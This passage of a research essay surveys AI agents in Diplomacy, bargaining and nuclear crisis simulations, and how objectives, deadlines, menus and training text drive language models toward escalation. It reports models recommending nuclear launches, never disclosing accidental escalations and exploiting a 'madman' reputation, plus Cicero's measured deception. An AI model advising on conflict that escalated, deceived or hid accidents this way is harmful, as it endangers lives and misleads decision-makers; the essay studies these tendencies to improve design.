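| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Agent trained as a best reply to imitated human play | 23% | 6 |
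| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, and the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players. Its lead over DORA is much clearer. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Diplodocus cooperated better because it predicted other players better, though its reward still came from its own result on the board. An agent that has to bargain therefore benefits from a good model of the other players, even if it is entirely selfish.

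### Cicero's messages and its tactics

Later in 2022, the same group at Meta added conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes their agent Cicero, which played the version of the game in which players send private messages. Cicero first uses the position and the conversation so far to predict what each player will do. A planner then chooses Cicero's orders, using networks trained by self-play that penalised departures from human behaviour. The planner also picks a move to seek from the player Cicero is messaging, from among those that player is likely to accept. A language model writes a message that fits both players' moves, and filters remove messages that make no sense or give away too much.

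Cicero's language model learned from nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 human games. It writes messages to fit the orders Cicero plans to give, so they are usually honest about its current plans, although those plans can change before the turn ends. Honest messages make coordination easier, because an ally who knows about a planned move can support it, but they can also warn the target of an attack.

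Cicero entered 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

That result could be due to good negotiation or good tactics. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other and only three could send messages. Those three sent either Cicero's normal messages, only its messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

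Messages about moves were the most useful, but they gained a player only 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia, a middling power, gained a player 2.8. This test may understate the benefit of messages, because copies of the same agent already share conventions and so need to communicate less than different agents would.

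Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also ran about two dozen games with people. Cicero won nearly all of them, including games against top players. But people could reliably tell which player it was, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive towards people than human players were. Its messages were mostly about immediate exchanges, while the best human players used theirs to build alliances. Together, the two tests suggest that Cicero won mainly because it chose better moves. Talking may still have helped, since an agent that stayed silent or wrote nonsense might have found fewer allies among people.

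### Training language models to bargain

More recent work trains language models by reinforcement learning on bargaining itself. The effect depends heavily on how the designers score a deal.

*SPIRAL* includes a trading game, Simple Negotiation, among its zero-sum games. Two players own goods such as wheat and wood, which they value differently, so both can gain by trading. But training reduces the result to a win, a draw or a loss. Suppose the player whose goods increase more in value wins. A trade worth 3 to one player and 5 to the other benefits both, but the first player loses the game by agreeing to it. A trade worth 4 to each results in a draw, the same as not trading. If both players knew each other's values, neither would have any reason to accept a trade that benefited the other more, and they could make no trades at all.

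Training a small model this way on Simple Negotiation alone raised its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, from 16% to 39%. Its average score on reasoning tests also rose, from 34% to 40%. However, the standard instruction-tuned version of the model won 46% of its negotiation games without this training. Win rates also don't measure whether the trades left both players better off.

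The zero-sum approach remains popular. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses a similar exchange of five resources and classes it as an adversarial task, alongside a game in which players trick each other into saying a secret word. In October 2026, *GameSmith* proposed scaling up zero-sum self-play with synthesised games.

Other researchers reward what the agent gains from a deal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to buy products from another language model. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the price they agree on, the buyer's reward is

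(B − P) / |B − C|

With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, buying at $35 earns 0.75. Failing to agree earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1.

Before training, the buyer tended to open close to its budget and give in quickly. During training, it first learned to make very low offers, and for a while the sellers kept walking away. It then moderated its offers, and later became aggressive again but also more persuasive. By the end, it closed 92% of the possible deals, up from 73%, and captured 84% of the available gain in those deals, up from 24%.

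In one example, the trained buyer had a budget of $56. It opened at $10, rose to $30 and said it could go no higher. Any buyer could say this without penalty, so by Fearon's argument the seller should have learned nothing from it, but the seller accepted. A skill that relies on a gullible opponent may be of little use against a more careful one.

The results against a stronger seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, are less favourable to the training. If each possible deal has a total gain of 1, the figures that Liu and colleagues report imply roughly these averages:

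| Buyer | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Lost because no deal was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained buyer | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

The trained buyer did better for itself but wasted more of the joint gain than GPT-5.4 did. It still reached deals more often than before training, when it reached them only 60% of the time. So whether the training harmed bargaining depends on whether the buyer is compared with GPT-5.4 or with its untrained self, and on whether one counts the buyer's gain or the total.

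Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found that a firm negotiator can also reach agreement often. They ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened with ambitious demands and then made measured concessions. It had the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. The most accommodating model had the smallest share and the lowest rate of agreement when it was the buyer.

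Bergemann and colleagues also trained smaller models in two stages. Imitating synthetic negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored the number of deals but reversed part of the increase in the models' share. They blame the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from the acceptance of a bad deal. A model trained this way learns to close deals, including some that it should refuse. A designer who rewarded a simulated state for ending wars, whatever the terms, could expect a similar problem.

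*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes the same weakness in an untrained model, which often acted as if agreement were valuable in itself. Through reinforcement learning, the model learned which terms to protect. In job negotiations, it held firm on the position, workplace and company while bargaining over salary and holiday. Holding firm on only some terms can help both sides if they care most about different things, for example if one state mainly wants a port and the other mainly wants recognition.

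Even perfectly trained agents would miss some deals that would benefit both sides. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their price limits secret, and either might value the good more, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Similarly, no procedure can guarantee peace between states that are unsure of each other's strength.

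### What a board game leaves out of war

Diplomacy is closer to war than chess is, because its players have to find allies and decide whom to trust. But its rules are fixed and everyone knows them. All units are equally strong, every player can see where they are, and the players' orders alone determine the next position. Players can be unsure what their rivals will do, but they know how many units each rival has and how well those units fight, so they cannot misjudge a rival's strength as Russia misjudged that of Japan's army in 1904.

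Fighting in Diplomacy also doesn't reduce the total that the players compete for. A lost unit matters only because it weakens a player's position, and the game ends with the same 34 supply centres it started with. The players therefore lack the main reason states have for making peace. Because their scores always add up to 1, the seven players have no bargaining range as a group unless they disagree about their prospects. Allies can still both gain if a third player loses. Experienced players often agree to draws, usually after working together to stop anyone from winning.

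This also affects how agents treat restraint. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests ordinary language models on Diplomacy, reports that Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. The researchers rewrote its instructions to encourage attacks, and the final version included the slogan "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE." That is reasonable advice for a player who needs more supply centres, but not for a state in a crisis, where halting can signal limited aims.

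There is also no peace after the game. To save time, each game in the Diplodocus tournament had a chance of ending every year from 1909, and the final score depended only on the position at that moment. Players never had to govern a captured province or live beside a neighbour they had betrayed. Because they were anonymous, a broken promise could not damage their reputation in the next game. For states, these later consequences decide whether many settlements are worth accepting.

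The method that made Diplodocus and Cicero compatible with people would also be hard to transfer to war, because it needs many examples of human play. Meta's researchers had 125,261 games of Diplomacy, while Min's records of fighting and negotiation cover only 92 wars.

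## Language models in crisis simulations with different objectives

The agents that bargained over goods and played Diplomacy had learned from rewards. In most crisis simulations, by contrast, researchers take a language model that a company has already trained, describe a crisis in a prompt and ask the model what its country does next. They don't adjust the model after a win or a loss. These simulations test how a stated goal and a scoring rule affect the way a general-purpose model behaves. The scoring rule can influence the model only through the text it is given, such as the rules in its prompt and the results of earlier turns, so the simulations can't show what training on win probability does to an agent.

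### A nuclear crisis scored by territory

In the widely discussed *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next action. It then announces an intended action and chooses an actual one, which may be different. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The models see only descriptions of the actions, not the number between −95 and 1,000 that the simulator gives each one.

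The side that chose the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap. The game ends when the balance reaches 5 in either side's favour. Otherwise, the winner is the side ahead at the deadline or after 40 turns. Payne explains in the appendix that territory stands for any kind of strategic advantage, and describes the contest as zero-sum: "one side's gain is the other's loss".

Under this rule, the balance stays the same whether both sides propose a ceasefire or both launch an all-out conventional war. The war destroys forces on both sides, but those losses don't count in deciding who has won. A side that proposes a ceasefire (−15) while the other mounts a major offensive (80) loses more ground than if it had returned to its starting positions (0). The two sides cannot end the game on agreed terms.

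The simulator also awards territory for threats. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities is worth 850 if either side has already used a nuclear weapon, and 350 otherwise. In the game between two copies of Claude, one was close to defeat on turn 5, with a balance of −3.95. On turn 7 it threatened the enemy's cities while its opponent made a lesser threat, and it won the game outright. It won without the opponent ever choosing to give way, because the simulator in effect scores coercion as if it were brute force.

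### Concessions, threats and nuclear use

No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which range from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne calls the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

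The rules and prompts could explain much of it. Conceding lost more ground than standing still and brought nothing in return. The scenarios also pushed the models to maximise territory, though Payne gave them no general instruction to do so. In one scenario, he told them that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership. In a third, he told them that whoever held more territory after 15 turns would take a whole mining concession, with no partial victory.

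Every game had a winner, also partly because of the scoring. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. After 40 turns the balance was −0.48, and Payne calls the result a stalemate. Two governments might both consider this a success, but under the scoring one of them lost.

The models' threats usually failed, with the opponent choosing a less aggressive action on the next turn after only 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats (27%). Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73% includes cases where the opponent's level of aggression didn't change. The 27% rate is close to the historical success rates of US threats, but taking a milder action for one turn is a much weaker test of success than meeting a demand.

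We would expect this from Schelling's condition that coercion requires the two sides' interests not to be wholly opposed. Giving way meant losing territory, and a side that had gained some by threatening had every reason to keep threatening.

The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of nuclear escalation. Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game against its own copy as two appearances.

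| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of strategic attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Commentators usually cite another figure from the paper, that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use. This figure is higher because it counts a game if either side crossed the threshold. Both measures probably overstate actual use, because Payne counts every action numbered 450 or more, including threats against cities. GPT-5.2 also never chose strategic nuclear war. Both times it reached that level, it had chosen a less extreme action, which the simulator escalated to represent an accident.

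Such accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and the simulator notified only the side responsible. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Admitting an accident might prevent a war in a real crisis, but in this contest looking reckless might benefit a model. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had opened "a 'madman' window".

Signaling restraint did not help either. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restrained actions and then took them. Its opponents inferred that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of these games against other models. In a dispute that the sides could settle, restraint might have shown that GPT-5.2 had limited aims and would keep a deal, but in these games its opponents could use that information only to take more territory.

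### What changed when one side had to prevail

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a simulation that at first turned out very differently. The two analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had language models play two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. They ran three versions:

- The players set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
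- Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The players again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
- Red received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The game then led to nuclear use.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation in these games may depend on the objectives designers set rather than on the models' dispositions. In terms of the bargaining model, an instruction to settle a dispute on one's own terms resembles a demand for the whole prize, so Red would have failed its task by accepting a compromise over the border.

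The evidence is thin because they ran each version only a few times. Suppose they ran the second and third versions three times each, and three of those six runs ended in nuclear use for reasons unrelated to the objective. There would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three were runs with the objective.

League and Dawson also acknowledge at least two differences from Payne's design. Their players started without assigned goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. However, their players seem to have written their own moves in all three versions, so the lack of a menu can't explain why the third version differed from the second. Their results are therefore better evidence that an objective can cause escalation than that an objective caused the escalation in Payne's games.

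Peaceful outcomes are also hard to learn from. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a language model proposes moves for each side in the Cuban missile crisis, and software then evaluates the payoffs and works backwards from the possible endings. Over 60 runs, 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation. This fits the idea that models settle when the payoffs favour settling, but the real crisis also ended that way, and the models' training data surely included accounts of it, so they may have been repeating history. League and Dawson saw this problem in a set of Napoleonic games, in which France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened before.

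### Training text and the same objective in two languages

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, instead blame the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been published on how to stop a conventional war from becoming nuclear, or on how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them.

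If this is right, models should differ, or respond to cues that evoke different parts of their training, even with the same objective. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides the best evidence that they do. Nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last of ten rounds in a contest with Beta over a resource. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected them to "WIN", which meant controlling more of the resource than Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Launching them would eliminate Beta and win at once, and the prompt included no casualties or other downsides.

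Touchent ran each case 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often four of the models launched in English and Japanese.

| | Sides level, English | Sides level, Japanese | Alpha far ahead, English | Alpha far ahead, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| **Gemini Pro 3.1** | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
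| **GPT-5.2** | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

When each side has 30% of the resource, a launch guarantees a win, while a conventional attack may bring only a tie. An adviser that cares only about winning should launch, but Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in either language. When Alpha leads by 55% to 10%, it can guarantee a win by matching the strongest action open to Beta. The same adviser should then be indifferent about whether to launch, but GPT-5.2 launched every time in English. The stated objective alone can't explain either result, so the models' training must matter.

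Touchent also gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it to reason in either English or Japanese. With Alpha far ahead, Claude launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% of the time in Japanese. The goal, the rules and nearly all of the wording were the same in both cases. When reasoning in Japanese, Claude more often mentioned moral duty and civilian deaths, neither of which appeared in the prompt.

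These results show that training matters, but they do not show which part of it matters. Touchent did not examine the text the models were first trained on, and companies also differ in how they train their models after that stage. Payne suspects that one of these later methods, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate. Panda and Reddie attribute nearly the opposite hypothesis to Payne, that this method makes models escalate.

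The results don't rule out the objective as a cause either. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, even when Alpha was already far ahead. In one run, GPT-5.2 wrote that launching had "no modeled cost". An agent trained on a reward that left out casualties would have the same reason to launch.

Models can also misread an objective. In one run with Alpha far ahead, Claude Sonnet wrote that a win by 45 points and a win by 100 would both count as wins. It then recommended a launch because "the mission is to maximize control", although the objective in its prompt was only to have more control than Beta.

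### Deadlines

Payne's results changed sharply in the 12 games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games against other models and crossed the tactical-use threshold in all of them, compared with 17% of its appearances without a deadline. It was behind on the last turn of the contest for the mining concession, and reasoned that using a nuclear weapon would be extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It won by using one.

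The deadline gave GPT-5.2 a reason to gamble because the side that was slightly behind would get nothing. If the two sides were going to share the minerals in proportion to the territory they held, GPT-5.2 would have had less to gain from a last-minute strike. A leader who would lose power after even a modest defeat has the same reason to gamble.

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change. Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested deadlines more cleanly in a simple game. Two agents repeatedly choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. Each agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacks. Both prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack, so the game is not zero-sum.

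Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four conditions, divided equally among four models.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81% |
| Two agents who know that there are exactly 10 periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages, length unknown | 42.5% |

Every game stopped after 10 periods, so announcing the deadline changed only what the agents knew. Anthropic's Sonnet, playing against a copy of itself, never attacked when it didn't know the game's length, but all 20 of its games ended in war when it knew. This is what game theory predicts. In the final period, each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Three-quarters of these wars began in the first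 period.

A deadline can therefore cause conflict even when both sides would benefit from peace. But it can't be the only cause, since most games without a known end also led to war. The models also differed greatly, with 96% of GPT-5's games ending in war across all four conditions, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's.

Wars were less common when the agents could send messages, but most of the reduction came before either agent had read anything from the other. The agents could read each other's messages only from the second period, and nearly all the wars, with or without messages, began in the first. Chupilkin credits communication with letting agents signal their intentions and build trust, but perhaps being asked to write a public message led the models to treat the game as one that called for cooperation.

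### Menus and wording

A menu can encourage escalation if most of its options are aggressive. Of Payne's 30 actions, 21 apply pressure or force. A menu can also suggest actions that a player would not have thought of. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which eight simulated countries chose from 27 options, including negotiation. All five models showed some escalation at first, even in a scenario that began without an attack. So including peaceful options isn't enough to prevent escalation, but we can't tell from the experiment what the same models would have done without a menu.

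When players write their own moves, somebody has to decide what those moves achieve. If another language model acts as referee, it may turn an ambiguous order into a serious attack. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this kind of failure "escalation-through-adjudication" and argues that nobody should use such games to inform policy without an auditable case that they are safe. Differences between games with menus and games with free moves could therefore come from the referee's rulings rather than the players' choices.

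The wording of a scenario also affects escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after text that primed them to think about coercion, while text emphasizing law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) compares scenarios with and without added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. Its escalation scenarios always add both kinds of sentence together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Payne's regime-survival scenario likewise combines an existential threat, a deadline and a statement that "all options must be considered".

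### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most of these studies changed the language, the deadline or the framing of the crisis. League and Dawson changed the objective directly, but in too few runs to be conclusive. They propose a larger experiment that would keep the model version and scenario fixed while varying the objective and the use of a menu. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs.

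Adding a deadline as a third factor would give eight combinations. With 50 runs of each, researchers could compare 200 runs with an objective to 200 without one, and make the same comparison for the menu and the deadline. This would measure each factor's average effect on the rate of nuclear use to within about 10 percentage points.

| Change that most reduces nuclear use | Likely main cause |
|---|---|
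| Removing the instruction to prevail | The objective |
| Letting players write their own moves | The menu |
| Removing the deadline | The deadline |
| None of these | The model's training, or the scenario itself |

The causes may also work together. For example, an instruction to prevail might lead to nuclear use only when time is running out. Measuring such a combined effect as precisely as the effect of a single cause would take about four times as many runs. The same referee should judge every move, whether the player wrote it or picked it from a menu, so that the referee doesn't distort the comparison.

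The experiment should also separate the goal in the prompt from the simulator's scoring rule. Payne has published the code, so other researchers could keep the scenarios and the menu but stop awarding territory for threats, or let both sides gain from a ceasefire. If models then made concessions, the scoring rule would explain their earlier refusal better than an inability to capitulate would.

Testing the effect of training text requires a different experiment, because changing a prompt doesn't change what a model was trained on. Researchers could take two copies of a model with public weights and train one further on accounts of how leaders ended wars and stepped back from crises, and the other on the same amount of writing about deterrence and coercion. Both copies would then play the same games. Panda and Reddie urge strategists to write more about de-escalation, partly because models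 will learn from it, and this experiment would show whether such writing is likely to change what models do.

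## Objectives that give value to a settlement

An experimenter can edit a prompt to change the goals of a country played by a language model. A designer who trains an agent can also change its reward, its opponents and the limits on its actions. A hypothetical crisis shows how much the reward alone can matter.

### One crisis, two objectives

B holds a territory worth 100 to each side, and A wants it. If A attacks, it has a 60% chance of taking the whole territory. War costs A 20 and B 30. The crisis lasts three turns:

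- On turn 1, A either holds back or mobilises. Mobilising costs 15 and raises its chance of winning to 70%.
- On turn 2, B offers A a share of the territory.
- On turn 3, A accepts the offer or attacks.

B assumes that A cares about terms, so it offers 5 more than A could expect from attacking. If A held back, the offer is 60 − 20 + 5 = 45. If A mobilised, it is 70 − 20 + 5 = 55.

Two agents take turns playing A. One maximises its chance of winning and counts any settlement as a draw, worth half a win. The other adds up the territory it gets and subtracts its costs.

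| What A does | Score for the win maximiser | Payoff for the agent that values terms | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, accepts 45 | 0.5 | 45 | 55 |
| Holds back, attacks | 0.6 | 40 | 10 |
| Mobilises, accepts 55 | 0.5 | 40 | 45 |
| Mobilises, attacks | 0.7 | 35 | 0 |

The win maximiser mobilises and then attacks, which is the worst outcome in the table for both sides once territory and costs count. The agent that values terms does not mobilise, because mobilising would gain it 10 in territory at a cost of 15. It then accepts a settlement of 45, which is better than the 40 it expects from war.

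The win maximiser does even worse if B knows its objective. Suppose B can strike first on turn 2, which lowers A's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If A has mobilised and will attack whatever the offer, B gets 0 by waiting and 50 − 30 = 20 by striking, so it strikes. The win maximiser then wins only 50% of the time, and its payoff in territory and costs falls to 15. B has no reason to strike the agent that values terms, because B gets 55 from a settlement and only 30 from a first strike.

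### Payoffs over terms and costs

Unlike a standard game-playing agent, the agent that values terms has a reward that depends on what it ends up with and what it spent, and it has an action for accepting terms. A fuller version could also propose them.

As in the earlier dispute over territory, penalizing the agent for the losses it suffers in fighting isn't enough, because if every settlement still counts as a draw, the agent treats an offer of 1 the same as an offer of 45.

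To give terms a value, someone has to put territory and lives on the same scale. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes this as an ethical judgement as well as a military one, since it assigns a value to both a life and a military objective. In the crisis, the agent accepts 45 as long as its losses from war are valued at more than 15. If the designer values the same casualties at only 10, the agent attacks.

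The simulation also has to continue after the deal. If there is a 20% chance that B later takes everything back, an offer of 45 is worth 36 on average, and the agent does better by attacking. An agent trained in a game that ends when the deal is signed will never learn to account for this risk.

Another difficulty is that an agent penalized for its losses will look for ways to avoid them, such as sending drones. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) points out that the opponent can't tell whether a state uses machines because they work best or because it is unwilling to suffer. Using them may therefore make the state look irresolute. This is consistent with evidence Lindsay cites that militants tend to respond to drone strikes with more attacks on civilians, who can still be hurt.

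Finally, payoffs like these make the game mixed-motive, so agents from separate training runs may fail to agree, as in the ultimatum game.

### Added costs in MiniHedgemony

*MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford student project by Wang and Soatto, tests what happens when designers add caution to a war game's reward. It simplifies Hedgemony, a RAND game about dividing limited defence resources. In the simplified version, an attacker and a defender choose moves simultaneously for 20 turns. Each side first trained for 150 million steps against an opponent that followed fixed rules, then against saved past versions of the other side.

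With the game's own scoring, the agents improved steadily over about 50 generations. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the attacker rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600 and the defender from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. The attacker improved about 1.8 times as fast for the same amount of training. Wang and Soatto think defence is harder to learn because it depends more on working out the opponent's plans.

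They also tried a reward that penalised bad outcomes more heavily and one that penalised actions. Neither made the agents better strategists; instead they became passive, and many games ran out of time. Both sides sometimes learned to protect their scores instead of competing.

To see a likely reason, suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1 and running out of time 0. An agent should then attack whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. If a loss counts double, it needs a chance above 67%, and if attacking also subtracts 0.1 from its score, it needs a chance above 70%. If both sides are scored this way, neither attacks when their chances of winning are between 30% and 70%.

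Wang and Soatto's explanation is that Hedgemony already rewards caution, so the extra penalties counted it twice. They also note that added rewards generally change which strategy is best. The known exception is a bonus that depends only on how promising a position is, which the agent gains when it reaches the position and loses when it leaves. They avoided this kind of bonus because they wanted to change the agent's behaviour.

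The project is good evidence that a plausible penalty can have an unwanted effect, but it reveals little about whether agents can learn to value settlements. Wang and Soatto describe no action for offering terms, so an agent could avoid losses only by doing less. They don't report how large the penalties were, and a smaller one might have worked. The training method may also have caused some of the trouble, since an early version of their setup collapsed partway through training, which they fixed by limiting how fast the agents could change. They planned to compare the strategies that different rewards produced, but the agents with added penalties never learned well enough for that.

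It's also debatable whether passive play was a failure. Wang and Soatto wanted decisive games, so they counted timeouts against the agents. If a timeout represented two states staying at peace, a high timeout rate might be the best result in the experiment. The designer would have to decide what the end of the game represents before judging the play.

### Opponents with different goals and resolve

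Better payoffs for the agent won't help much if its opponents are unrealistic. A designer can prepare a list of opponents, each with its own payoffs, and draw one at random for each training game. The agent isn't told which opponent it faces, so it has to infer this from the opponent's actions.

Game theorists have long modelled unknown opponents this way, with chance choosing a hidden "type" at the start. Garrido-Merchán points out that reinforcement learning researchers use the same construction when an agent must act without knowing some fixed fact about its environment. They can therefore use existing training methods for hidden information, provided the opponents don't keep changing as they learn.

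This would have helped in the earlier occupation game, because an agent trained against insurgents with their real payoffs would at least have faced raids.

Levels of resolve matter in the same way. Suppose that on turn 3 of the crisis, A can also answer B's offer of 45 with a final demand for 65, which would leave B 35. A weak B, for which war costs 30, expects only 10 from war and accepts. A resolute B, for which war costs 2, expects 38 and refuses. The demand gets A 65 from a weak opponent and a war worth 40 with a resolute one, so it is better than accepting 45 if more than 20% of opponents are weak.

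If half of the training opponents are weak, the agent learns to make the demand and averages 52.5. But if only 10% of real opponents are weak, the same policy leads to war 90% of the time and averages 42.5, which is less than B's offer. Training would not reveal the mistake. The designer sets the proportion of weak opponents based on beliefs about real governments, and there are few crises from which to estimate that proportion.

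The opponent may also want something that isn't on the list. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect this to be common, because an enemy facing a machine that solves one problem well has a strong reason to give it a different one. The enemy may pursue unexpected aims, use new tactics or corrupt the data the machine learns from. A longer list makes the agent harder to surprise, but an enemy that knows about the list can look for what is missing.

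### Aims and limits set by political leaders

Another approach leaves people to judge the value of a settlement. Political leaders decide what the force should achieve, what it must not do and when it should stop, and the agent looks for the best plan within those limits. In the crisis, leaders could forbid mobilisation and order the agent to accept any offer of at least 40. Even the win maximiser would then refrain from mobilising and accept the offer of 45.

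RAND built a similar division into an automated war game in the 1980s. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes a program in which a model of the national leadership chooses a war plan and sets limits on the military commands below it. The commands fill in the details and run the war. They can ask for more freedom, and the leadership model reconsiders if events cross certain bounds, for example because the enemy escalates. In one illustrative set of rules, once the war in Europe reaches demonstrative nuclear strikes, the Soviet leadership allows two of its commands to use nuclear weapons if their plans call for it, and withholds permission from the others.

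In the RAND program, people wrote the rules at every level. Training agents to work in a hierarchy has proved difficult. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, trained commander, manager and operator agents for a combat simulation, but the full hierarchy did not improve performance in initial tests. A simpler version worked better, with a learned agent making the high-level decisions and scripts handling the rest. All of these levels were military, so none of the agents had to decide the purpose of the fighting.

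A limit on casualties also gives an agent no reason to reduce them further once a plan is within the limit. Suppose leaders allow up to 500 casualties. One plan has an 80% chance of success and would cause 499 casualties, and another has a 79% chance and would cause 50. An agent that maximises its chance of success within the limit chooses the first. The leaders would almost certainly have preferred the second, but they had specified only a maximum.

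Leaders can try to fix this with more rules, but they can't always tell in advance which military actions will matter politically. Goldfarb and Lindsay cite US Marine general Charles Krulak's idea of the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose actions on one street can affect the whole war. They expect AI to make such cases more common, because it lets junior personnel do more over a larger area. If a small tactical decision can change what the enemy will accept, it is risky to leave all such decisions to an agent that values only its assigned objective.

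### Models of each side's leaders

RAND also tried to represent the leaders. Traditional war games used human teams, which made them slow and expensive, and one game gave little evidence of what would have happened under a different president or Soviet leader. *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (Davis, 1984) describes how RAND replaced the teams with a Red Agent for the Soviet side, a Blue Agent for the American side and another model for other countries. A separate program worked out the results of combat. People could still take over any of the roles.

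The first Red Agent, demonstrated in 1981, rated each situation on fifteen scales. It then found the closest match among a small number of stored situations and took the action listed for that match. Later versions used many explicit rules, which analysts could read and change. Davis argued that military realism required "discarding optimizing models based on simple-minded images of war" and giving more weight to qualitative judgements of risk and value.

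Because nobody knew how Soviet or American leaders would behave in a major war, the team built several models of each, calling the Soviet ones Ivans and the American ones Sams. For each model, an analyst wrote a short essay on the leader's outlook, filled in a checklist of traits such as willingness to use nuclear weapons, and then turned both into rules. Ivan K represented a fairly aggressive leader who held the United States in contempt but strongly wanted to avoid nuclear war. This leader might settle for northern Iran if the United States left the region. Sam 5 represented a leader who would use a few nuclear weapons to show resolve, but would regard the strategy as a failure if general tactical nuclear war followed.

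Before acting, a leadership model tested its chosen plan in its own simulation, which used its beliefs about the enemy and could therefore be wrong. Davis and colleagues give the example of a cautious Ivan that has invaded Iran and met a small American force. It first considers a plan for a quick conventional victory. If every test predicts failure, it will probably end the war with partial gains instead of using nuclear weapons or attacking in Europe. A win maximiser would have no reason to settle for partial gains while it still had any chance of victory.

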